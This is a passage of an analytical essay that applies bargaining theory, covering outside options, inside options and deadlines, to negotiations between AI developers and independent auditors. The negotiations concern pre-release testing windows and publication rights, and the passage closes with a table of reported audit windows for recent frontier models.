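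A developer that wants to keep its model's internals private can offer more queries to an auditor checking for bias and expect a similar audit. The same offer would help an auditor that suspects manipulated evidence much less. Goyal and colleagues see such exchange rates between queries and internal access as a basis for negotiation, which seems right. But they used their own small classifiers for two of the three tasks and did not study days of access or publication rights. Negotiators would need rates for large models and for the terms they dispute.

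### When the order of the terms matters

If the sides settle issues one at a time instead of bargaining over everything together, the order can change the result. In *The importance of the agenda in bargaining* (1990), Fershtman studied this kind of bargaining between players who disagree about which issue is the most important. The order affected the final outcome, and the outcome could be inefficient, meaning another deal would have been better for both. Bargainers therefore have reason to argue about the agenda first.

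Inderst (1998), in *Multi-Issue Bargaining with Endogenous Agenda*, found that the order of the issues still matters when both sides are very patient, even though the first-mover advantage disappears. Inderst also concluded that when the players can choose the agenda, they should usually bargain over packages, though there can be other equilibria with considerable delay.

In *First Things First?*, Flamini finds that parties who must negotiate issues one at a time can agree on the order. If both consider the same issue the most important, both prefer to start with it. If a refusal on one issue might end the talks, both prefer to leave that issue until later so that it doesn't endanger the rest. This second result could apply to the window if a developer is likely to walk away over its release date.

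*The Game of Negotiations* (Busch and Horstmann, 1999) adds that the order of issues can depend on when agreements take effect. In its model, only the buyer knows how much it values one of the two goods. If the buyer uses separate offers to show that its valuation is low, the issue with a known value comes first when each agreement takes effect immediately, and the larger issue comes first when nothing takes effect until everything is settled. An audit contract is usually closer to the second case, because testing can't begin until the main terms are in place.

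Publication is the term most likely to be negotiated separately from the rest. Under a contract like OpenAI's, which requires written approval for publication, the two sides sign before testing starts but settle much of what the auditor can say after it has findings. By then the model may be on sale, and the developer has little to lose from a slow approval, while the auditor's findings are going out of date.

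Suppose, then, that the two agree on the window before release and bargain over publication afterwards, with their discount factors swapped. The developer now keeps 98 per cent of the value each week and the auditor 90. If the auditor makes the first proposal, by sending a draft, it gets only 17 per cent of the publication range. Using the same points as before, the three ways of bargaining compare like this:

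| How the sides bargain | Window | Auditor's share of the publication range | Developer's points | Auditor's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms before release, separately | 17.5 days | 83% | 17 | 83 |
| Both terms before release, as a package | 11.5 days | 100% | 40 | 83 |
| Window before release, publication after | 17.5 days | 17% | 37 | 37 |

If the two sides leave the publication term until after release, the auditor loses more than half its points. The developer also does slightly worse than with a package, but much better than if it settled both terms separately before release. A hurried developer that doesn't expect a package therefore has good reason to leave the publication clause vague, and the auditor has good reason to insist on exact wording while the developer is still waiting to launch.

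The last row simplifies by treating the two talks as unconnected. Flamini points out that a player who cares about the second issue will concede more on the first to reach it. An auditor that expects to publish something valuable might therefore accept fewer days.

Patience can hurt a bargainer when the parties negotiate issues one after another. In Flamini's *Strategic Effects and Incentives in Multi-issue Bargaining Games*, a first mover who minds less about waiting for the second issue gives away more on the first. The first mover benefits from this patience only if it is also the more patient side within each round of talks. Otherwise it concedes too much and ends up worse off. The auditor in the running example meets this condition before release but not afterwards, when the developer is the one that can wait.

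### Predictions that evidence could refute

These predictions apply when the developer loses more by waiting than the auditor does, and can't release without a deal.

1. Evaluation windows will be long. If the two sides dispute a range of 5 to 20 working days, they should settle nearer to 20, at about 17 or 18 days with the discount factors used here. A shorter window fits the model only if the auditor got something it valued more in return. Short windows together with shallow access and a developer's veto over publication would count strongly against it.

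2. The auditor's terms will improve as competition to release intensifies, because each week of delay then costs the developer more. If auditors get worse terms when several developers are racing to launch, the prediction fails, with two exceptions. The split won't change if competition makes the auditor proportionally more impatient too. The window could also shrink if competition lowers the most the developer will accept. With a limit of 15 days instead of 20, and a discount factor of 0.80 instead of 0.90, the auditor's share rises to 91 per cent but the window falls to about 14 days. A developer that truly can't release without a deal has little reason to lower its limit like that.

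3. Making the first offer will bring little benefit. In the example it is worth a quarter of a day to either side. If the side that drafts the contract regularly gets much better terms, some other advantage is at work.

4. The two sides will agree without delay, on the first offer. Weeks of haggling over terms would refute this, as would talks that collapse when a deal would have left both sides better off.

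## What if the developer can release the model without an audit?

The predictions so far assume that the developer can't release its model without a deal. But unless a law forbids it, the developer can usually end the talks and launch if they go badly. In economics, a side's outside option is what it can get by leaving the talks for good.

Any alternative to a deal seems likely to help the person who has it. Ana's bicycle is worth $100 to her and $160 to Ben, and if they are equally patient and exchange offers quickly, the price is $130. Suppose a shop now offers Ana $120. She can gain $20 without Ben, so perhaps she should keep that $20 and split the remaining $40 equally with him, which makes the price $140. Economists call this rule splitting the difference.

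In 1984, Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed that alternating offers lead to a different result. If the shop offers Ana $120, the price stays at $130, because Ben knows she would not turn down $130 to take less. If the shop offers $145, her threat to leave is credible and Ben has to match the offer. He has no reason to pay more, so the price is $145, not the $152.50 they would reach by splitting the difference.

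This result is the outside option principle. A side's alternative affects the deal only if it is worth more than what that side would get from the deal anyway, in which case the other side must match it. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of an employee who earns £65,001 and threatens to leave for a job that pays £65,000. The employer can safely refuse to raise the salary.

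### A floor under the developer's share

In the running example, the developer and the auditor bargain over an audit window of between 5 and 20 days, with discount factors of 0.90 for the developer and 0.98 for the auditor. Let w be the value to the developer of releasing without an audit, on a scale where a 20-day window is worth 0 and a 5-day window is worth 1. If w is 0.70, an unaudited release is as good for the developer as a 9.5-day window, which gives it 70 per cent of the 15 disputed days.

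Suppose that the developer can leave only when it is answering an offer. It can accept the offer, leave and get w, or refuse and make its own offer a week later. If it gets a share x when it makes the offer, waiting is worth 0.90·x to it now. Let s be the smallest share it will accept. Then

s = the larger of 0.90·x and w

When the developer makes the offer, it must give the auditor what the auditor could get by waiting, just as before:

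x = 1 − 0.98·(1 − s)

If w is small, the equations reduce to those of the original game. The developer then gets 0.15 when it answers an offer and 0.17 when it makes one. An unaudited release worth 0.10 would give the developer less than either amount, so it has no effect, and the window is still 17.7 days if the auditor makes the first offer.

If w is 0.70, the auditor has to offer the developer 0.70 and keeps 0.30, so the window is 9.5 days. If the developer makes the first offer, the window is 9.4 days. The developer would gain nothing by rejecting the auditor's offer to make its own, because the 0.706 it would then get is worth only 0.64 after a week's delay.

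The developer is still the more impatient side, but its impatience no longer affects the length of the audit window. The window would be 9.5 days whether the developer lost 5, 10 or 20 per cent a week from delay, because it can leave the negotiation and release the model immediately.

For comparison, the last column of this table shows the split if the developer first received the value of its outside option and the two sides then divided the rest according to their patience.

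| Value of an unaudited release to the developer | Window under the outside option principle, if the auditor offers first | Window under a patience-weighted split of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 17.7 days | 16.3 days |
| 0.30 | 15.5 days | 13.8 days |
| 0.50 | 12.5 days | 11.3 days |
| 0.70 | 9.5 days | 8.8 days |
| 0.90 | 6.5 days | 6.3 days |

If the developer's outside option changes the terms of the deal, it also determines which side gains from having one. With w at 0.70, the developer does no better with the 9.5-day window than by releasing unaudited, so the auditor gets the whole surplus.

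The auditor can do much better if the two sides also bargain over publication. In the earlier example, the developer assigned 70 of its 100 points to the window and 30 to publication, and the auditor did the reverse. Suppose an unaudited release is worth 70 points to the developer. If the auditor gets 30 per cent of each term, it has 30 points. If it instead accepts a 5-day window in return for complete freedom to publish, it has 70 points and the developer still has 70. A developer that can easily leave the negotiation and cares mainly about time is therefore likely to agree to a short window with generous publication rights.

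The principle depends on when a side can leave. If the developer can also leave as soon as the auditor refuses its offer, it may be able to turn that offer into an ultimatum. Many divisions are then possible, some after a long delay. Real developers can leave whenever they like, so the auditor might get less than 9.5 days.

The alternative must also have a fixed value. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller whose alternative is a second buyer, who also bargains. Suppose Ana could gain at most $60 from Ben and $40 from another buyer, and all three are very patient. Under the outside option principle, she gains $40. She does gain $40 if everyone's strategy depends only on the current situation, but if strategies can also depend on earlier offers, she can gain anything from $30 to $60. A developer who could hire another auditor instead is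 in a position more like Ana's.

### Do people bargain this way?

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the principle against the older approach, which treats outside options as disagreement payoffs in the Nash solution and so gives each side its outside option plus half the remaining surplus. The principle's prediction performed well by comparison.

The experiment is good evidence for the principle over splitting the difference, but weaker evidence that bargainers calculate as the theory assumes. When players are equally patient and the outside option is small, the principle predicts a nearly equal split, and so would a simple preference for fairness. Results with large outside options are more informative, because an equal split would then give one player less than they could get by leaving.

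A later experiment, Kahn and Murnighan's (1993) *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the outside options, the discount factors, the chance that the game would end, and who moved first. The results were much less favourable to the theory and largely refuted its predictions. Players often failed to get all the available gains. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Even so, behaviour tended to differ more between two versions of the game when the theory predicted a larger difference.

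The Weg and Zwick experiment described earlier also counts against the principle, because an option to quit and receive nothing made the division much more equal. A good alternative generally seems to improve a bargainer's terms, but the exact floor and the claim that a poor alternative has no effect are less reliable. An auditor with no alternative may well ask for more than 9.5 days, and some talks could fail as a result.

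Zwick and Mak suggest why people might accept that a bargainer with a good outside option should get more. People don't object when a basketball team has tall players, but they would object to a court that slopes in one team's favour. Zwick and Mak think people see an outside option as something the bargainer brings to the negotiation, like height, and see an advantage from the rules, such as making the last offer, as like the slope. If they are right, an auditor may find it hard to dismiss a developer's argument that it could launch tomorrow without an audit.

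### What an unaudited release is worth

The value of an unaudited release depends partly on the customers. Most chatbot users will probably never read an audit report, but a hospital or a bank might want one before it signs a contract. Reputation matters more when rivals publish audits of their models, because a missing audit is then easier to notice.

Legal liability could encourage or discourage a developer from agreeing to an audit. If a model causes harm, a developer that skipped a customary audit may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. But an audit can create a written record that the developer knew about a danger and released the model anyway. A developer that expects bad findings might therefore think it legally safer to skip the audit.

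A public promise to use outside auditors makes an unaudited release less attractive, because the developer would have to break its word. This weakens the developer's position in the talks. Muthoo describes public commitments that have the opposite effect. For example, a government may tell its voters that it will never give up a disputed territory, which makes its demand more credible because backing down would hurt it politically. The developer's promise instead makes it harder to leave the talks. A vague promise of "external testing" does little to constrain the developer, since a few days with any auditor might satisfy it.

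The pressure to release also hurts the auditor by making an unaudited launch more attractive. Suppose launching without an audit is worth 80 per cent as much as launching with one on the same day, and each day of testing delays the launch by a day. The developer then compares losing 20 per cent by launching now with what it would lose by waiting for the audit to finish.

If the launch loses 5 per cent of its value each week, the developer prefers the audit as long as the window is under about 22 days, so it would accept the full 20 days. If the weekly loss is 10 per cent, it accepts at most 10.6 days. At 20 per cent, it accepts at most 5 days, the shortest window the auditor considers worthwhile. The auditor can get everything up to these limits, so the model also predicts these windows if the auditor makes the first offer.

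When developers can release a model without an audit, competition to release worsens the auditor's terms, reversing the earlier prediction. Evidence that audit windows shrink as competition intensifies would therefore fit the bargaining model, provided that the developers could release without an audit.

### When the auditor can walk away

Auditors can decline as well. Apollo Research, for example, chose not to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor can also test the model after release, or tell the public that the developer refused access.

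The auditor can rarely get better terms by threatening to wait and test the public version. If the developer can't release without a deal, the auditor already gets about 83 per cent of the disputed range, and testing the public version is unlikely to be better than that. If an unaudited release is worth 0.70 to the developer, it will not agree to more than 9.5 days of early access. If testing the public version is as useful to the auditor as 8 days of early access, the auditor would rather accept 9.5 days than wait, so its threat to leave is not credible. If testing the public version is as useful as 10 days of early access, no window suits both sides, and the audit doesn't happen.

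An auditor can still decline a deal that would leave it worse off. A rushed audit that the auditor can't describe freely may let the developer advertise an outside review while the public learns little. An auditor that cares about its credibility could reasonably prefer no audit to one like that.

Telling the public about a refusal makes an unaudited release less valuable to the developer. If the expected publicity reduces that value from 0.70 to 0.50, the audit window lengthens from 9.5 days to 12.5. Once the value falls below about 0.15, further bad publicity makes no difference, because the developer would already rather make a deal than leave. The auditor must be free to speak, so it should be careful about signing a confidentiality agreement that covers the negotiations.

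The developer must also believe that the auditor would carry out its threat. Muthoo imagines a corrupt policeman who catches a thief with a million stolen dollars. If they are equally impatient, they agree on a bribe of half a million dollars, however severe the legal penalty. The policeman would get nothing by reporting the thief, so his threat to do so is not credible.

An auditor that threatens to walk out and denounce a developer still offering acceptable terms is in the policeman's position. Even if carrying out the threat could do the developer great harm, the threat doesn't help the auditor, because the auditor would lose the audit too. A warning that it will publish the developer's refusal if the developer leaves the talks is more credible, because by then the auditor has no audit to lose. The auditor may still stay silent if it hopes to work with the developer again.

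An auditor can make its refusals more believable by publishing its minimum terms in advance. If it tells its donors that it will never let a developer veto its conclusions, it could lose their support by backing down. According to Muthoo, such a commitment strengthens a negotiator only if backing down would do the negotiator enough harm, and incompatible commitments on the two sides can end in stalemate. A published minimum might protect an auditor from an ultimatum, but if a developer would rather release without an audit than accept 10 days of access, publishing a minimum of 12 days won't get the auditor 12.

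### Benefits while the talks continue

A side's inside option is what it receives while the talks continue. Muthoo (1999), in *Inside Options*, considers a seller who benefits from her house until she sells it. If that benefit is worth g per week and her discount rate is r, a delay of Δ weeks gives her

g·(1 − e^(−r·Δ)) / r

The formula adds up the benefit over the delay, giving later weeks less weight. If she kept the house forever, the exponential term would disappear and the total would be g/r.

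For a developer, the inside option could be the value of using an unreleased model internally. Suppose this would be worth 0.10 on the scale used above if it continued for ever. The developer's discount factor is 0.90, so one week of it is worth 0.10 × (1 − 0.90), or 0.01. When the developer considers refusing an offer, it adds this 0.01 to the value of waiting:

s = 0.01 + 0.90·x

The equation for x stays the same. The developer now gets 0.24 instead of 0.15 when it answers an offer, and the window falls from 17.7 days to 16.4.

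An outside option worth 0.10 had no effect because the developer could get it only by giving up a better deal. The developer gets an inside option just by waiting, so splitting the difference is nearly right for inside options. When these are worth 0.30 and 0.70 in total, the windows are 13.9 and 8.8 days, almost the same as in the last column of the table.

This calculation applies only to benefits that end when the model is released. The seller loses her house when she sells it, but a developer can keep using its model internally after launch, and a benefit it has either way does not affect the terms. The developer does lose something at launch if it has to move computing power from its own research to serving customers, or if rivals can then use the model too.

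Internal use can also reduce what the developer loses by launching late, for instance by speeding up work on the next model. If it cuts that loss from 10 per cent a week to 5, the window shrinks from 17.7 days to 15.9, even if the developer keeps using the model internally after launch.

Inside options stop affecting the terms when one side has a good enough outside option. Muthoo gives the example of a marriage where the wife copes better with quarrels than her husband does. This helps her in their negotiations unless he has an attractive alternative to the marriage, in which case his threat to leave determines the terms. Likewise, if an unaudited release is worth 0.70, the window is 9.5 days with or without the internal use worth 0.10. Internal use therefore helps a developer most when releasing without an audit is impossible or worth little.

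What each side receives during the talks can also depend on how the two sides behave. *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020), a survey of the economics of strikes, gives the example that most countries let employees keep working under an expired contract while their union negotiates. The union can accept that arrangement for now or call a strike.

In the bargaining model of Fernandez and Glazer (1989), *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, the union decides in each period whether to strike. The model has subgame perfect equilibria with several periods of strikes before an agreement, although both sides are rational and fully informed. Haller and Holden (1990), in *A letter to the editor on wage bargaining*, also showed that strikes can occur under complete information. Each side can be willing to endure a strike if making a better offer early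 would lead both sides to switch to an equilibrium that is worse for the side that made the offer.

The same thing can happen outside wage talks. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the payoffs during a disagreement depend on what both players do. They found that the game can have many equilibria, some with delay, if the players are patient enough. The length of the delay depends on these payoffs, not on the discount factor.

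During a dispute over an audit, an auditor that already tests a developer's released models could suspend that work, and the developer could offer the new model to selected customers. With options like these, the two sides might haggle for weeks even if neither is hiding anything from the other.

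## Does a fixed release date work like impatience?

The calculations so far have treated release pressure as a steady loss, with each week of talks taking a percentage off the value of the launch. But people often use "release pressure" to mean a fixed date. If a developer has booked a launch for the 30th, an auditor who signs on the 31st gets no pre-release access because the model is already public. Fatima and colleagues treat a deadline for the talks as a separate constraint from any loss over time in the value of what the sides are trading.

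The effect of a fixed release date depends on what happens if the two sides haven't agreed by then. The developer may lose the launch or release without an audit.

### If the launch is lost

Suppose the whole value of a launch comes from one sale to a bank, which will sign with a rival unless it receives the audited model by a certain day. If the developer and the auditor miss that day, neither gets anything. They have time for three more offers, a week apart, and their discount factors are still 0.90 for the developer and 0.98 for the auditor.

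Because there is now a last round, both sides can reason backwards from it. Suppose the developer makes the first and third offers. If the auditor rejects the third offer, it gets nothing, so the developer can keep the whole disputed range of 15 days. When the auditor makes the second offer, the developer can wait a week and get everything, which is worth 0.90 of the range to it now. The auditor therefore has to offer 0.90 and keeps 0.10. When the developer makes the first offer, the auditor can wait a week for that 0.10, which is worth 0.098 to it now. The developer therefore offers 0.098 and keeps about 90 per cent of the range, which makes the window 6.5 days.

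If the auditor makes the first and third offers, the same calculation gives it 98 per cent and a window of 19.7 days. The developer is less patient than the auditor in both games, but with so little time left, who makes the last offer matters far more than patience.

The effect wears off slowly as the date moves further away:

| Weekly offers left | Window if the developer makes the first and last offers | Window if the auditor makes the first and last offers |
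|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 days | 19.7 days |
| 11 | 10.8 days | 18.9 days |
| 25 | 14.7 days | 18.2 days |
| 51 | 16.9 days | 17.8 days |
| No last offer | 17.5 days | 17.7 days |

With weekly offers, the two sides need about a year of bargaining to get close to the result without a fixed release date. Even if they reply faster and exchange offers daily during the same final fortnight, a developer who makes the last offer still gets 90 per cent.

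In real talks, nobody decides in advance who makes the last offer, so each side may stall in the hope of making it. Ma and Manove (1993), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, study talks in which either side can delay, but an offer takes a random time to arrive. In their equilibrium, the players stall at first, then make and reject offers. They agree late, and sometimes wait too long and miss the deadline. On average the split is close to even, since neither side can be sure of making the last offer.

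The result is similar if a coin toss decides who makes the third offer in the running example. Each side then expects half the range from that round, and working back from there gives a window of 13.1 days, whoever starts. Without a fixed date, the hurried developer would have to accept 17.5 days, so the date saves it more than four days. Esade's *Tik tok tactics*, a business school's summary of research on time pressure, similarly advises that the side with the higher costs of delay may do well to impose a deadline. The tactic is dangerous for this developer, though, because it would lose the sale if it missed the date.

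### If the release goes ahead anyway

Now suppose the release will happen in 20 working days, whatever the talks produce. Testing no longer delays the launch, so the developer has much less reason to argue over how long testing lasts. The two sides argue about the other terms, such as depth of access and publication, and the auditor tests for the days that remain after they sign.

The developer doesn't have to leave the talks to get an unaudited release, because it gets one if the two sides are still talking when the release date arrives. An unaudited release therefore determines its disagreement payoff, and the pie is whatever the two sides gain beyond that.

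Each week of talks removes five days of testing. The first week cuts the window from 20 days to 15, which is a quarter of its value to the auditor if every day is equally useful, so the auditor's discount factor is 0.75. The developer loses something as well, since a shorter audit finds fewer faults, but it can still tell customers that an outsider tested the model. Let its discount factor be 0.98. If the developer makes the first offer, its share is

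(1 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.98 × 0.75) = 0.25 / 0.265

or about 94 per cent. When the developer was the one losing more by waiting, the same formula gave it 17 per cent. The developer may be just as anxious to launch as before, but the talks no longer hold up the launch, so the auditor has become the impatient side.

A constant discount factor is only an approximation here. After four weeks, a factor of 0.75 would still leave the auditor with 6.3 days of testing, although by then the model is on sale. The auditor actually loses 25 per cent of the remaining window in the first week, 33 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and everything in the fourth. So this game also has a last round, and the two sides can reason backwards from it. If the auditor makes the last offer, the terms divide like this:

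| Days of testing left | Who makes the offer | Developer's share | Auditor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Auditor | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | Developer | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | Auditor | 49% | 51% |
| 20 | Developer | 62% | 38% |

With 10 days left, the auditor could wait a week and dictate the terms, but it would then have only 5 days to use them. Getting half of what it wants now is therefore worth as much to it as getting everything in a week. The auditor faces the same trade-off with 20 days left, and the developer ends up with 62 per cent even though the auditor makes the last offer. If the developer makes the last offer, it gets 97 per cent. If the two sides make offers daily, the developer gets 81 per cent when the auditor makes the last offer and 97 per cent when the developer does, assuming that even a single day of testing is of some use. So 94 per cent is probably too high as a general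 figure, but the developer gets the better terms in every version.

Opening the talks earlier hardly helps the auditor if both sides look ahead. Suppose they start eight weeks before the release instead of four, the auditor needs only the last four weeks for testing, and each side loses 2 per cent a week until those weeks begin. The auditor's share rises only from 38 per cent to 39, because both sides know what will happen if they are still talking when the testing window starts to shrink.

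A contract clause could do more by giving the auditor 20 working days from the day it receives the model and postponing the release if the model arrives late. Slow talks would then delay the release, so the developer would again lose from them. Regular assessments that aren't tied to releases would remove the deadline altogether. A law that gives a government a fixed number of days to review a model does the opposite, because it puts the government under the same time pressure as an auditor facing a fixed release date.

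Auditors may also resist such lopsided terms more than the theory predicts, as players did in the discounting experiments that Zwick and Mak review. Players with fixed costs of delay gave in more readily. The auditor's loss of five days a week looks like a fixed cost, but the value of those days depends on the access the developer has offered, so the auditor gives up almost nothing by refusing a nearly worthless offer. Some models might therefore be released without an audit even though both sides would have gained from one.

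### Secret dates and stubborn bargainers

Both games assume that the auditor knows the date, but developers often keep release plans confidential. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, model a negotiation in which each side has a firm deadline that the other can't see, and either can make an offer at any moment. In the only equilibrium outcome, both wait until the earlier deadline, when the side facing it concedes everything.

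Any offer reveals something about the deadline of the side that makes it. Suppose an auditor proposes to split the terms evenly. An auditor with plenty of time would have no need to, so the developer concludes that the auditor's deadline is near and waits. If the developer accepts instead, the auditor learns that it offered too much and should have waited. In most cases, patience and attitudes to risk then have no effect on the split.

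For audits, this means that the side whose time runs out first concedes. If the release will go ahead regardless, that side is usually the auditor, whose deadline is the last day on which testing is still worth starting. If the developer needs a deal by a certain day and the auditor has no deadline, the developer concedes. This prediction is too extreme for most real talks, in which people make offers and compromise. It fits best when a side can wait silently until its deadline without losing anything, but an auditor with a shrinking window loses testing time as it waits.

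Bargainers can also have their own reasons to delay. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites Fershtman and Seidmann's 1993 result that talks last until the deadline if a side that rejects an offer is bound never to accept a worse one. An auditor whose board has turned down 10 days of access might be in this position, because it would be hard to justify accepting 8 days the following week. Each refusal then raises the least the auditor can accept, which gives the developer a reason not to make a serious offer early.

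Release dates are also uncertain, because a developer may find a fault in its model or hear that a rival is about to launch. Fanning (2016), in *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, assumes that neither side knows when the deadline will arrive, and that a few bargainers are obstinate and will never lower their demands. Reasonable bargainers then pretend to be obstinate and hold out, at the risk of running out of time, which explains why so many deals come just before deadlines. If obstinate bargainers are very rare and stick to fixed demands, the outcome approaches the Nash solution regardless of how impatient each side is. In the running example, that means an even split and a window of 12.5 days, however much the developer loses each week.

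### What people do under a deadline

Last-minute agreements are common outside the laboratory. Gneezy and colleagues cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70 per cent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 per cent on the day itself. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found that agreements in bargaining experiments also bunch near the end of the allotted time. Gneezy and colleagues describe this pattern as much more robust to changes in the set-up than other features of the outcome, such as who gets how much. The alternating-offers model with complete information can't produce this pattern, because the two sides agree in the first round.

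Gneezy and colleagues tested whether a deadline also changes the terms by designing a game in which it should reverse them. A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens, each worth five cents, and every offer must give both players at least one token. If the responder refuses, the proposer can make a higher offer or end the game, which leaves both with nothing. Without a deadline, the responder should get 24 tokens, because a proposer who cares only about money would always rather add a token than walk away. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer a single token, and the responder has no time to hold out for more.

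Ninety-six people played the game 25 times each, with a new random partner each time. In the last five games, responders accepted 12.9 tokens on average without a deadline, 11.4 with a three-minute deadline and 10.7 with a one-minute deadline. The deadline lowered the accepted amount, as theory predicts, but by about two tokens instead of 23. Some proposers also carried out a threat that is empty in theory, walking away with nothing in 38 of the 300 games without a deadline.

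The deadline had a larger effect when the proposer could turn to a second responder after failing to agree with the first. In the last five games, the average accepted offer was 10.1 tokens without a deadline and 7.1 with a three-minute one. A developer who has a launch date and can turn to another auditor is in a similar position to those proposers.

*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), which pooled the results of many other experiments, found that high time pressure usually made negotiators concede and cooperate more and made agreement more likely. The effect on their behaviour was weaker in complex negotiations and against inflexible opponents. An audit contract is fairly complex, so the average result may overstate the effect on auditors and developers.

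Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, argued that negotiators are wrong to hide a final deadline, although most assume it is a weakness. This suggests that a developer should tell the auditor its release date. Esade explains that a final deadline ends the talks for both sides, so a side that keeps it secret rushes to concede while the other takes its time, whereas both hurry if both know about it.

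Costs of delay differ from a fixed release date because they can be much higher for one side than for the other. Esade advises the side with higher costs to hide them. A developer following this advice would tell the auditor its release date but not how much money it loses each week of delay.

The experimental support for this advice is weaker than it appears. *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* reports an experiment that varied the time pressure, who knew about it, and how good each side's alternatives were. Negotiators did better when they revealed their deadlines, even if their alternatives were poor. But Moore has since said that his co-author Francesca Gino ran their 2008 study on revealing deadlines, collected the data and analysed it. His statement is on a site where co-authors record the source of the data in their joint papers and whether they plan retractions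 or replications. The result needs an independent replication before a developer relies on it.

A later study, *Myopic perception of having a deadline in negotiations*, tested the supposed error of thinking about a deadline's effect on oneself and forgetting its effect on the other side. The researchers corrected this error in some pairs before they negotiated under a tight deadline. The two sides' price limits moved closer together, but these pairs failed to reach a deal just as often as the others, and those that did agree settled on similar prices. Knowing that a deadline binds both sides doesn't seem to be enough to change the outcome.

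### Auditors and company managers

Financial auditors also negotiate under a deadline. A company's managers and its auditor may disagree about a figure in the accounts, and they have to settle it before the accounts are due. Regulators often set that date, so neither side controls it.

Bennett, Hatfield and Stefaniak (2015), in *The Effect of Deadline Pressure on Pre-Negotiation Positions*, asked auditors and chief financial officers what positions they would take into such a negotiation under high or low deadline pressure. The financial officers conceded more overall, but only the auditors conceded more when the deadline was close. The auditors also became less likely to plan contentious tactics. Bennett and colleagues had predicted this because contentious tactics take time, so the auditors, who were in the stronger position, had more to lose when time was short.

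This finding is a reason to doubt that a strong auditor will hold firm as a launch approaches. The evidence is only partial because participants stated their opening positions but didn't negotiate, so the study doesn't show who would have got the better deal.

The comparison with AI audits is also loose. A listed company needs its auditor's report to file its accounts, while most AI developers can launch without an audit report. The financial auditor has already seen the books and is arguing about what should be in them, which is more like a dispute over publishing an AI auditor's findings than one over access. A company can't move its regulator's filing date, whereas an AI developer usually chooses its own release date. The first and last differences suggest that an AI auditor is in a weaker position than the auditors in the experiment.

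### Can the date move?

Release dates are rarely as fixed as filing dates. A developer can usually postpone a launch if it is willing to accept lost sales, wasted advertising or embarrassment. In *Time-Pressured Negotiations*, Abramson calls a deadline false if the parties can extend it, and advises negotiators to test it by asking for more time.

A movable date, unlike a firm one, works like impatience, because missing it adds a loss from delay that only the developer bears. Suppose again that the developer can't release without a deal, and that missing its date takes 30 per cent off the value of the launch, once, after which the talks continue week by week. If the developer makes the last offer before the date, the auditor can refuse and make its own offer a week later, so the window is 17.5 days, the same as with no date. If the auditor makes the last offer, the developer will give up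 more to avoid the 30 per cent loss, and the window rises from 17.7 days to 18.4.

A developer that can release without an audit may therefore want to make its release date harder to move. It can do this by announcing the date publicly, since customers will plan around it and journalists will notice a delay. If the auditor believes that the launch will go ahead regardless, the auditor is under pressure to agree before the time left for an audit shrinks further, and the developer can expect to get most of what they are bargaining over. The developer loses little by announcing the date if it was going to launch then anyway.

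Esade gives Brexit as an example. After Britain voted in 2016 to leave the European Union, the other members refused to negotiate until Britain gave formal notice, which started a two-year clock. If the two years ended without an agreement, Britain would leave with no deal. Esade presents that prospect as daunting for Britain, so the deadline strengthened the EU's position. A public launch date can likewise strengthen a developer's position if the auditor has more to lose than the developer when time runs out without an agreement.

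Committing to a fixed release date as a bargaining tactic can backfire on a developer that has also specifically promised an outside audit before release. The developer must reach a deal with an auditor by that date or break one of the two commitments, and an auditor who knows this can hold out for better terms.

A developer could also leave the release date unannounced and put a time limit on its offer to the auditor. In the experiment reported in *Ultimatum Deadlines*, proposers tended to set limits that were too short. Under the paper's theory, a proposer who is unsure of the other side's situation should set a longer limit, unless the uncertainty is very large. An auditor may need several days to find staff and have a lawyer read the publication clause, so it might turn down terms under a short limit that it would have accepted with more time.

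An auditor that doubts a release date can follow Abramson's advice and ask for an extra week before discussing anything else. If the developer has recently postponed a launch to fix its own software, it will have trouble arguing that it can't postpone this one for an audit.

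## What terms have independent auditors obtained from developers?

Developers rarely publish their contracts with auditors, but they often disclose some of the terms when they release a model, mostly in system cards, which describe the model and its safety tests. Auditors disclose other terms in their own reports. These disclosures allow a rough test of the predictions for voluntary audits tied to a particular release.

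### How long auditors have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects published figures on access time. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and the compiler spot-checked and corrected the results. The compiler tells readers who need verified information to check the original sources. Figures that rest on this list alone are therefore provisional.

According to the list, METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, seven with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and about three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. Most later windows have lasted one or two weeks. METR (2026) gives the window for Claude Mythos 5.1 as 10 working days, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model repeats the figure. METR (2026) reports the same window for Claude Opus 5.5. The other rows in this table come from the list:

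| Model | Release | Auditor | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
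| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

The auditors appear to have made concessions on the amount of time they received. Every window in the table is at most about half of the 20 working days in the EU's Code of Practice. AEF-1, a 2025 standard, says evaluators often need at least 20 working days for a substantially new system.

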